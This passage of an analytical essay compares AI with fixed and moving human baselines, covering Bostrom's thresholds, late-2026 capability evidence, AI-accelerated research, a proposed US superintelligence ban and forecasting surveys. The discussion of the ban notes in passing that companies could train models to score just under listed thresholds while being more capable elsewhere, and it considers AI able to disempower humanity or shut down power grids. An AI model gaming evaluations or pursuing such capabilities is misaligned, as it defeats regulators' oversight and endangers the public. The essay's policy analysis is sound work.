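| System | Better than all people? | Efficient relative to people? | Optimal? |
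|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect player of noughts and crosses | No | Yes | Yes |
| Go program that Pelrine beat | Yes, in ordinary play | No | No |

A ceiling on performance can also make several thresholds coincide. At noughts and crosses, one careful adult plays as well as all of humanity, so a system reaches the human and civilisation baselines together. No system can be ten times better, because that adult already plays perfectly. On a test where experts score 98%, a system can't greatly exceed their score, but it could make a tenth as many mistakes. Whether it counts as ten times better might therefore depend on whether testers count right answers or errors.

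On some tasks, practical limits keep performance far below perfect. A comment on *Superintelligence 6* gave the example of finding the best schedule for many jobs. If a computer has to check every combination, each extra yes-or-no choice doubles the work, so a machine a million times faster can handle only about 20 more choices. The commenter argued that a system might be better than every expert at such problems and still lack the huge lead it would need to dominate the world. But programs for these problems had done surprisingly well in practice, the commenter noted, and a system may only need to find a good schedule rather than the best one.

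### When ability doesn't grow steadily

Both models treat ability as a single number that can be multiplied by ten, but even for one skill the choice of scale is partly arbitrary. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* illustrates this with Elo ratings, the standard measure of strength in chess. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 40 points every year, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against an unchanged opponent grow by about 26% a year. Whether the program's progress is linear or exponential therefore depends on the scale.

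The growth rates and the meaning of "ten times humanity" therefore also depend on the scale. The rule about humanity reaching strong superintelligence first doesn't depend on it, because the rule requires only a ranking that shows whether civilisation or the AI system is ahead. The rule holds however fast they grow, as long as AI starts behind and overtakes civilisation at most once.

Growth rates may also change. The paper describes a possible path on which AI first improves at the speed of human research. As AI does more of the research, each round of improvement takes less time, so growth accelerates. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles at a faster steady rate and eventually levels off. Acceleration makes a reversal less likely because people have less time to improve before AI reaches the fixed threshold.

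A system that stops improving can fall back below a threshold that had seemed lower while remaining above a higher one. Suppose a system grows at *r* = 1 and stops at 20 times civilisation's original ability. It passes the civilisation of its own day and then the threshold for strong superintelligence, in the usual order. If civilisation continues to grow at 2% a year without using the system, it overtakes the system in about year 150, even though the system is still strongly superintelligent by the original standard.

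The time each round of improvement takes can also change the order in which AI passes the thresholds. In Bostrom's example of explosive growth, a system becomes a thousand times more capable just before month 18. His calculation treats each improvement as immediately helping with the next. If instead each new version takes six months to build, and its gain depends only on the previous version's capability, the results change. With the other assumptions unchanged, the system is only 4 times as capable at month 18, about 222 times at month 36, and about 11,600 times at month 42.

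The last version jumps from 222 to 11,600. If the civilisation baseline were at 500 and strong superintelligence at 5,000, the system would pass both at once. Growth in large steps can therefore leave no time between passing the two thresholds, in which case the lower one would give no warning of the higher one.

### Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth

Thorstad accepts that AI may improve quickly for a while, but doubts that it can do so for long enough to become thousands of times more intelligent than people. He argues that this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that the philosophical case for it provides very little. Chalmers, for example, argued that a small advantage in design ability can have large results, because Alan Turing helped design a computer while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that one success at the start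 of a field doesn't show what will happen after researchers have made the easy discoveries.

He expects a slowdown for several reasons. For every billion inflation-adjusted dollars spent on drug research, US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. He thinks AIs doing research would face similar difficulties, because ideas become harder to find for people and AIs alike. Any part of the work that can't go faster will also hold back the rest. Factories, mines and power stations take time to build, and transistors can't shrink much further because the smallest are only about ten atoms wide.

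Thorstad also disputes Bostrom's assumption that recalcitrance falls as a system improves. He notes that the research effort needed to sustain progress in chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and concludes that improvement had become harder.

This criticism is weaker than it looks. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold over that period. The effort needed to add one more transistor therefore fell more than 100,000-fold, even though the effort for each doubling rose. Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort needed for a fixed amount of improvement, so it fell steeply when improvement is measured in transistors. If capability were proportional to the number of transistors, growth in his model would be slightly less explosive but still reach infinity in a finite time.

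Thorstad's better point is that capability may not be proportional to computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, where exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains. If each doubling of computing power adds the same small amount of intelligence, an 18-fold rise in the effort needed for each doubling means intelligence has become harder to improve.

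But the chess and Go results use Elo ratings, so the same gains are exponential when measured by the odds of winning. Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and METR's time horizons have since become one. AI has improved very quickly since he wrote in 2022, which weakens his case for expecting only modest gains, though not his point that rapid growth can end. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that measurements over a limited period can neither establish nor rule out a later explosion without strong assumptions about how growth will continue.

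If Thorstad is right, the effect on the order of the thresholds depends on what slows AI down. Harder problems would slow human progress as well. If the growth rates of AI and civilisation both halved, AI would take twice as long to reach each threshold in the first model, but the order would stay the same. A shortage of chips or electricity might slow AI much more than people, which would make a reversal more likely. If AI stalled before it reached ten times the ability of humanity in 2014, it would never be strongly superintelligent by that standard, even if civilisation later passed that level without it.

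## Where AI stands against each threshold in late 2026

By late 2026, AI had solved mathematical problems that generations of mathematicians had failed to solve. But when the research organisation Epoch AI gave the best models some of its own work, none met the standard it expects of an employee. How AI compares with people depends heavily on the task, and no existing test covers all the requirements of any threshold.

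### Software work

METR's time horizons are the best-known comparison between AI and skilled individuals. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best models now succeed half the time on tasks that take a person up to 27 hours. This time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, calls this about a work week, though 27 hours is closer to three and a half eight-hour days. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the people tested.

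According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people timed on an earlier version of the tasks were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR generally gave them the same instructions and tools as the AI systems and asked them to work as fast as they could. They were far more skilled at this work than Bostrom's representative adult, but they weren't the best in their fields.

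The people METR timed knew nothing about each task beforehand. METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer, because someone who already knew the project would be faster. A horizon of 27 hours therefore doesn't mean a model can replace 27 hours of an experienced employee's time. Nor does it mean the model has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

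The human times for the longest tasks are the weakest part of the measurement. In January, METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its suite that were eight hours or longer. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could therefore be anything from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time is much more reliable, since it changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether the people timed on the harder tasks were more skilled, as the AI Futures Project suspects.

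Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another problem by reanalysing results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models had already passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so the similar difficulty of shorter tasks can't explain their progress since then.

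Long horizons might also let AI do the work of whole teams. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a month-long project is easier to divide into parts than an hour's debugging. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers and divide projects of any size among the others. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks this probably won't fully work. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months, and people work better when they understand the whole project.

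### Unfamiliar puzzles

ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, uses a less demanding human baseline, an upper-median first attempt. A score of 100% means solving every puzzle in about as few moves as that attempt took.

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all the puzzles and the leading models scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% using a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, a result that ARC Prize verified. On the standard set-up, it scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

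The standard set-up is better for comparing models, and it is arguably fairer to the people tested, since nobody adapted the puzzles' controls to suit them. The adapted set-up better shows what OpenAI's technology can do, because a company that wanted the puzzles solved would use whatever software worked best. If the adapted score is the one that counts, AI has reached the test's human baseline. That is little evidence of superintelligence, though, because the baseline is well below the best human performance.

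### Real work and judgement

Tests based on real jobs compare AI with people who know the organisation they work for. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two in the title, which have the highest scores on its index of general AI capability. High test scores therefore don't guarantee work of a professional standard. But the result doesn't show that the models are below Bostrom's human baseline, because a representative adult would probably fail the same tasks.

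Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues more broadly that tests overstate what AI can do at work. He compared time horizons predicted from general test scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. Another of his comparisons implies that the real-work horizons were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

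The size of the gap is uncertain because Naam estimated the test horizons from another index. He also discusses the objection that some of the tasks may have been impossible for people too. But according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), OpenAI found a similar gap, with its models doing worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones.

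People still do better on some tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Accounts differ on how close the models came in designing tests. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below" a year earlier, while Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. METR's researchers, who specialise in this kind of work, were the standard for comparison.

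This pattern probably reflects how much developers train models on tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. The fourth also involves programming, but it gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and it showed no acceleration. Checkable answers therefore can't be the whole explanation.

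Meanwhile, people with AI tools are getting faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had to speed up a program that gives an AI model extra training. METR randomly gave them either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, an Anthropic model about four months newer. Those with Fable 5 were 1.8 times as fast, matching the others' eight-hour results in roughly 4.4 hours. In METR's earlier survey, people thought the value AI added to their work had grown by about half in a year. The pilot suggests the aided baseline can rise much faster, at least on a task where progress is easy to measure.

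### Open problems in mathematics

In mathematics, AI has moved beyond comparison with individuals. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems were solved in a recent six-month period, during a wave of results from AI and from mathematicians using it heavily. That is 16 times the pace of the best earlier year, which produced four solutions, and more than the total from 1992 to 2025. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

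The ranking is based on how often papers mention each problem, which favours problems that are famous or that other results depend on. Many mathematicians have probably tried to solve these. An obscure problem, however, may be labelled "open" when few people have tried it, or even when someone has already solved it. On a website that lists problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, 111 changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier without the site's keepers knowing (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

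Mentions don't measure difficulty, since a modest conjecture in a large field can attract more papers than a deep one in a small field. ProofAtlas's *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead ranks problems by having language models compare them in pairs and judge which is more important. AI has done well by this ranking too. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined hundreds of results that OpenAI released in one day in October and found that they covered 90 of ProofAtlas's 500 problems.

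OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 open problems, and the release covered 372 of them. The model fully solved 63% of these and solved special cases of another 27%. Each result used very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which disprove a conjecture by giving a case where it fails, so the model was not just searching quickly for exceptions. The success rate was about 9% on problems that, as far as OpenAI knew, nobody had solved before.

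Solving a problem that all mathematicians have failed to solve is stronger evidence than beating the best mathematician in a contest, because the comparison is with everyone who has worked on the problem, often for decades, using their colleagues' ideas, the published literature and computers. AI has exceeded civilisation on these problems if the measure is the best answer anyone can produce. A fixed baseline (humanity in 2014, when Bostrom's book was published) and a moving one (humanity today) give the same result for a problem that was open in 2014 and still open in early 2026.

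However, this evidence is only about mathematics, and mainly about solving problems. Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking, develop new theories and teach. The AI solutions also drew on mathematicians' work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick of his, and two papers that used it, in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two very different problems. The recent results also came from several systems, while the civilisation baseline is about a single system.

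A proof also has little effect on the rest of civilisation until someone uses it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical uses for OpenAI's October results, but in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he expected some to follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas or people let AI apply them. Even then, excellence in mathematics would not be evidence that a system could do what humanity does in medicine, government or farming. No system is known to be near the civilisation baseline across all fields, let alone strong superintelligence.

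### How close is the crossover?

Anthropic has published the most direct figures on how much AI contributes to improving AI. In September 2026, it estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate how far AI had automated the work, so the estimate depends on Claude models rating Claude's work fairly.

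Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. It saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its figures may be closer to Anthropic's than they look, because the two companies measure different things. The same kind of work, led by AI while a person supervised and sometimes redirected it, could count towards either Anthropic's 26% or Google's 88%.

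In an interview published on 29 November, the Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. This is hard to reconcile with the October report, which credited an unusually good result mostly to more computing power and investment. The crossover requires self-improvement to be the main factor, which it may not be even if Kavukcuoglu is right.

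The share of work that AI leads doesn't measure Bostrom's crossover, because leading a task differs from contributing most of the useful effort. Suppose Claude leads 26 of 100 research tasks and does all the work on them, while people lead the other 74. If each task led by people is three times as valuable and Claude does nothing on them, Claude contributes only about a tenth of the total. If all the tasks are equally valuable and Claude does half the work on those led by people, it contributes 63%. A 26% share could therefore be far short of the crossover or already past it.

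A better approach is to ask how much slower progress would be without AI. If AI makes progress *u* times as fast as it would otherwise be, its share of current progress is

$$1-\frac{1}{u}.$$

If progress is proportional to effort, AI supplies more than half of the effort when *u* exceeds 2.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this implies AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Crediting AI with 80% of one doubling gives almost the same figure,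 since 2<sup>0.8</sup> is 1.74.

The table applies this calculation to the whole range. The last column assumes, for illustration, that doubling the pace takes four times the effort, because researchers get in one another's way or have to wait for experiments.

| Pace compared with before | Speed-up due to AI | AI's share if pace is proportional to effort | AI's share if double the pace takes four times the effort |
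|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.23 times | 19% | 34% |
| 2 times | 1.74 times | 43% | 67% |
| 3 times | 2.41 times | 58% | 83% |

On METR's central estimate, whether AI has passed the crossover depends on how quickly extra effort stops paying off. Lifland and colleagues believe speeding up overall progress by 1.7 times is a much bigger achievement than making employees 1.7 times as productive, which favours the last column. But the calculation treats effort as a single quantity, while Bostrom wanted the system to be ahead in every significant way of improving it. Outside companies still supply Anthropic's chips.

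The evidence for the speed-up is also hard to check. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit one sudden jump with no lasting change in pace. The acceleration is clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. It is reasonable to conclude that Anthropic is near the crossover, but not that it has passed it. Google DeepMind's October figures suggest that Google DeepMind is further from it.

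### The order so far

AI has probably passed Bostrom's human baseline on most intellectual tasks that a person can do at a computer. This is an inference from tests that compare AI with much more skilled people, because nobody has compared the latest models with a representative sample of adults across the full range of abilities. If so, the overall order matches Bostrom's chart, with the crossover next and the civilisation baseline some way above it.

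Mathematics is the exception, because AI solved problems there that no human had been able to solve while it was still failing to meet one small organisation's standard for its staff. Uneven abilities make this kind of reversal possible. The result in mathematics is the year's most certain, since a proof is either right or wrong, but it is limited to one field and doesn't put any system above the civilisation baseline as a whole.

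The crossover will probably also come before AI greatly exceeds the best people in virtually all fields. AI may already supply close to half the effort at one leading company, even though its judgement is still worse than specialists'. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers some time in 2027, but put the chance of AI that matches top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their forecast relies heavily on METR's redacted report, so it isn't independent evidence that the crossover will come first.

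The order is less certain if the crossover has to hold for every significant part of AI research. One part is choosing what to investigate, which requires a kind of judgement AI still lacks. The crossover would then not happen until AI's judgement matched that of the best researchers. By then, AI might already exceed them at nearly everything else, so it could reach both thresholds at almost the same time.

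## Fixed or moving baselines in laws, forecasts and tests

A law against superintelligence, a forecast of its arrival and a test of a particular model all need a human baseline, but not necessarily the same one, because they serve different purposes.

Laws and forecasts need a standard that people can check later, which favours comparing AI with humans as they were at a fixed date. Suppose a forecaster writes in 2026 that AI will outperform the best chemists by 2040. Nobody can score the forecast in 2040 without knowing whether the forecaster meant the chemists of 2026 or those of 2040. Similarly, a company needs to know whether the law will allow a model before training it.

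Patent law already uses a human baseline fixed at a date. A US patent examiner asks whether an invention would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field before the inventor applied for the patent. Without that date, many good inventions would fail this test, because ordinary engineers find them obvious after learning about them.

A baseline fixed at one date describes living people less accurately as time passes. By 2040, knowing that a system outperforms the chemists of 2026 may not help anyone decide whether chemists working then can check its results.

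Drexler's argument implies that judging whether AI could overpower people requires a moving baseline that includes their current defences. The answer can then change even if the AI system stays the same, and nobody can check it by letting the system try. Exercises on simulated networks help, but governments keep some of their defences secret, so even a careful developer has to guess.

When an employer decides whether to replace a worker with AI, the right comparison is with what the worker can do using the tools available at the time. Suppose a legal assistant could draft 4 acceptable contracts a day in 2014 and can draft 12 with today's AI, while the AI alone drafts 10. An employer who dismisses her today loses 2 contracts a day, even though the AI drafts two and a half times as many as she did in 2014. If she costs $300 a day, keeping her makes financial sense only if those 2 contracts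 are worth at least $150 each. The drawback is that this baseline goes out of date with every new release of the software.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent US ban on superintelligence. The bill has not become law, and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that it was unlikely to pass Congress. Its wording still matters because Sanders and Casar are trying to turn the idea of superintelligence into a criminal offence.

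*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary released by Sanders and Casar on 3 September, gives two tests for superintelligence, either of which is enough. The performance test covers AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in "a broad range" of fields or tasks. The disempowerment test covers AI that could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

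As summarised, the performance test doesn't specify whose performance counts, at what date or with what tools. Because a system only has to "match" human performance, the test also covers human-level AI. "A broad range" is also much less than virtually all fields. The test probably covers models already on sale if "human" means a typical adult, but it may not cover any model yet if "human" means the best expert in each field. These readings differ greatly, and the law carries prison sentences of up to 20 years.

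The summary also includes a system that "can easily be modified" to reach the required level. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, scored above 90% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles only with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. If 90% were the legal threshold, the model's status would depend on whether that adaptation counted as easy.

The wording seems to have changed before the sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September. On the day of the summary, the press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) already described systems that "surpass human intelligence", which leaves out those that only match it. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the introduced version as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed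 by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) also uses "exceeds". Both articles are journalists' paraphrases, but in each the system must be better than people. That would exclude a system that only matches its human baseline, but it would not settle whose ability sets the baseline, and "most" could mean 51 fields out of 100.

The disempowerment test has a moving baseline, because whether AI could disempower humanity depends on our defences. Suppose a model could shut down most of the world's power grids in 2027. If engineers secure the grids by 2029, the same model might become legal. If governments later let those defences decay, the model could become illegal again without its owner doing anything.

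Drexler's distinction between supercapabilities and superpowers applies here because the test concerns what a system could do to a defended world. That suits the law's purpose, since its sponsors worry mainly about losing control of AI. But a developer can't measure the world's defences before training a model. The test also covers "undermining" the US government, which is much easier than disempowering humanity. A skilled propaganda system might do it without being good at anything else.

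According to Reason's opinion piece *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill also bans systems that don't meet its definition of superintelligence if they have even one of six "precursor" traits, meaning traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include deceiving people, hacking into computers, and giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

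Some of these traits have human baselines of their own. Whether a system "greatly accelerates" research depends on how fast researchers would go without it. Uplift is the help a system gives beyond what people could already use. If the baseline includes last year's models, a slightly more helpful new model gives little uplift, even if last year's gave a great deal. A series of small steps could then add up to a large danger without any model failing the test. Comparing each model with what people could do without AI in a stated year would prevent this.

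Reason objects that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. This is a fair reading of the text, since the sponsors' own press release on the introduced bill says that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which is almost the wording of the first trait. The objection is less damaging to the sponsors than it sounds, because they want to stop companies before they reach superintelligence, and a ban that applied only afterwards would come too late. But this means that the bill's scope depends mostly on the precursor traits, and less on the comparison with human cognition than its title suggests.

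A regulator could make the performance test usable by publishing a list of tasks, the scores of a described group of people in a stated year, and the margin by which a system must exceed those scores. It could revise the list every two years and apply each revision only to systems whose training began later. Developers would know the rule in advance, and the law would not permanently compare systems with the people of 2026. However, companies could train their models to score just below the threshold on the listed tasks while making them much more capable at other tasks.

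### Rules that don't compare AI with people

Lawmakers can avoid having to agree on what a human can do by regulating something other than ability. According to Stan, the bill's temporary pause would apply to systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations. A company can calculate the number of operations before it starts training, and a court can check it afterwards from records of the chips used and how long they ran.

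But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to ability, and it becomes a worse one as methods improve. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two thirds every year, a model that needs 10<sup>25</sup> operations today would need about 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> after four years, far below the limit. An unchanged limit would then allow much more capable systems. To keep the limit at the same level of ability, lawmakers would have to lower it every year, and they would need to measure ability to know by how much.

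The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public appeal that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is much less precise. Its introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". That threshold is much higher than the performance test in the sponsors' summary, because AI must beat people by a significant margin on nearly every task. The description doesn't give a date or say what tools people may use, and "all humans" could mean each person separately or everyone working together.

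Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. In March 2026 a draft bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quoted their demand for a prohibition "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely, along with "strong public buy-in". These conditions depend on what scientists and the public think at the time, so the threshold for lifting the prohibition can move even if neither AI nor human ability changes.

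The vagueness does little harm in an appeal, because people who disagree about the exact threshold can still sign it. In a criminal law, the same wording could send people to prison for misreading it. The March draft instead proposed a moratorium on building AI data centres, which inspectors can identify without measuring intelligence.

### A new federal name for AI

While Congress was considering a ban on superintelligence, the US government began using almost the same word for AI in general. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September 2026. The law firm Wiley (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that the order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, reports, websites and other documents that are not statutes.

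The order left existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants unchanged. It took its definition from an existing law, which defines AI as a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that people set. The definition has no human baseline. A spam filter decides which messages to block, so it would count as super intelligence in a federal report, even though a ten-year-old is better at almost everything.

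Others kept the older meanings. Giella reports that California's governor told the state's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a leading language model that had reached or was close to "the high bar of super intelligence". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". He gives a margin, which most definitions lack, but does not specify which humans he means or at what date.

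The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, so the deadline was 28 November. No draft appears to have been public by 6 December, when Giella still gave the borrowed definition. The adviser may have submitted one privately, since the order required only a proposal. Only Congress can change a statutory definition.

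Until it does, the order does not affect the meaning of the Sanders and Casar bill, which would apply its own definition. If Congress passed the ban and also adopted the new federal name, the terms could cause confusion, because one law could use "superintelligence" for systems that are illegal to build and another could use "super intelligence" for the software that sorts the government's post. Wiley also warns that federal language could diverge from the terms in state laws, international standards and companies' own compliance rules.

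### Forecasts

Surveys about future AI often define the machines more carefully than the people. The research group AI Impacts asks AI researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Unaided" means without human help, but the question doesn't specify whether the workers may use AI.

If workers may use the same machines, the copying problem means the machines can never be "better", though they may still be cheaper because they need no salary. The question makes sense only if the workers don't have the same AI. Most researchers presumably read it that way, but some may have imagined present-day workers and others workers in 2050 with ordinary software.

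Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than workers by 2047. When researchers were asked about every *occupation* instead, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so it is hard to see why the second date should be 69 years later. The gap suggests that wording can change a forecast more than any plausible change in human ability.

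In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute used a more specific human baseline, asking when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) in 2047. Both groups answered in April and May 2026, before the autumn's results in mathematics.

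The 2050 forecast assumes that AI will reach the threshold this century. Suppose an expert gives an 80% chance that it will do so by 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it does. The expert then gives only a 40% chance that AI will reach the threshold by 2050. Quoting the year without the assumption overstates the expert's confidence.

The institute's figure is also hard to compare with the AI Impacts figure, even though the dates are similar. The institute leaves out work that is mainly physical, which should make its threshold easier to reach, but it requires AI to beat strong professionals rather than just "human workers". Different people answered the two surveys, three years apart.

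The phrase "90th-percentile professionals" does not specify whether they are the professionals of 2026 or those working when AI reaches the threshold. The table shows how much this difference could matter if AI improves steadily and would overtake the professionals of 2026 in 2050, while professionals improve by 2% a year.

| AI's yearly improvement | Overtakes professionals of 2026 | Overtakes professionals of its own day |
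|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2050 | Late 2050 |
| 25% | 2050 | 2052 |
| 10% | 2050 | 2056 |
| 5% | 2050 | 2066 |

If AI improves quickly, forecasters can ignore the difference between a fixed and a moving baseline. The difference becomes serious if AI progress slows, or if professionals improve much faster than 2% a year because they use AI. A system under test may never overtake professionals whose tools improve as fast as it does.

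The list of occupations can change too. Suppose employers stop hiring people for any job that AI does better. By 2050, the remaining occupations would be those in which people still had an advantage, so "every occupation" would always include some that AI had not mastered. AI could take over nine tenths of today's work without meeting the definition. A fixed list of the occupations of 2026 avoids this problem, but it would include some that no longer existed by 2050 and omit new ones.

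The forecasting website Metaculus uses a more precise baseline in its question on "weakly general" AI. One part requires a system to score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020, compared with the students of the corresponding year. The question lists that score as 600 for 2016. Later changes in schools or students can't affect the result. However, the exam covers a tiny part of what people mean by intelligence, and AI passed that level of mathematics long before it could do most jobs.

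For broad questions, forecasters could have today's professionals complete a large set of real tasks and seal the work in an archive. In 2050, judges could compare this work with an AI system's without knowing which was which. That would largely solve the main problem with a fixed baseline, which is that nobody can give a new test to people from the past. But the archive would have to stay secret for decades, and judges might recognise the human work by its old-fashioned style.

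### What a test should report

Test designers have the advantage of being able to measure people and AI at about the same time. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and found many too poorly designed or described to support a comparison with AI. Their checklist for future reports covers who the participants were, how testers recruited them, how many took part, their training, instructions and pay, and how certain the results are. People and models should also face the same questions under comparable conditions, or the report should explain the differences.

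What a claim like "better than humans" means depends on these details. Beating 20 students who spent five minutes on each question for a small fee is a different achievement from beating 20 specialists who had a day and were offered a bonus for correct answers.

A report should also give the month of the test and the AI tools people could use. A ban on AI works only if someone enforces it. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues asked online workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% of them had used a language model. A human baseline from such a group would partly measure the model's performance. Watching people work in a room without internet access would prevent this, but it costs more and limits who can take part.

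Where the law relies on IQ scores, the age of a test's baseline can help decide whether a prisoner is executed. In 2002 the US Supreme Court ruled that states may not execute people with intellectual disabilities, and courts commonly look for an IQ of around 70 or below. Because average scores rose for decades, someone who takes an old edition of a test is compared with a lower-scoring sample and gets a higher score. If scores rise 3 points a decade, a 74 on a 20-year-old edition corresponds to a 68 on a new one. Courts have disagreed about whether to correct for this.

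How soon testers should measure people again depends on how fast people's ability is changing and how precise the first measurement was. If 50 people take a test on which scores have a standard deviation of 15, the margin of error on their average is about 4.2 points either way. If unaided ability changes by 0.28 points a year, as IQ scores did for much of the twentieth century, it takes 15 years to change by 4.2 points. Testing people every year would mostly record chance differences between samples.

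A baseline for people with AI tools goes out of date much sooner. If aided performance rises by 54% a year, as responses to METR's survey suggest, a baseline with a 10% margin of error is out of date in under three months. Testers who can't repeat it that often should describe the result as a comparison with people using AI tools from a specific month, not just "people using AI".

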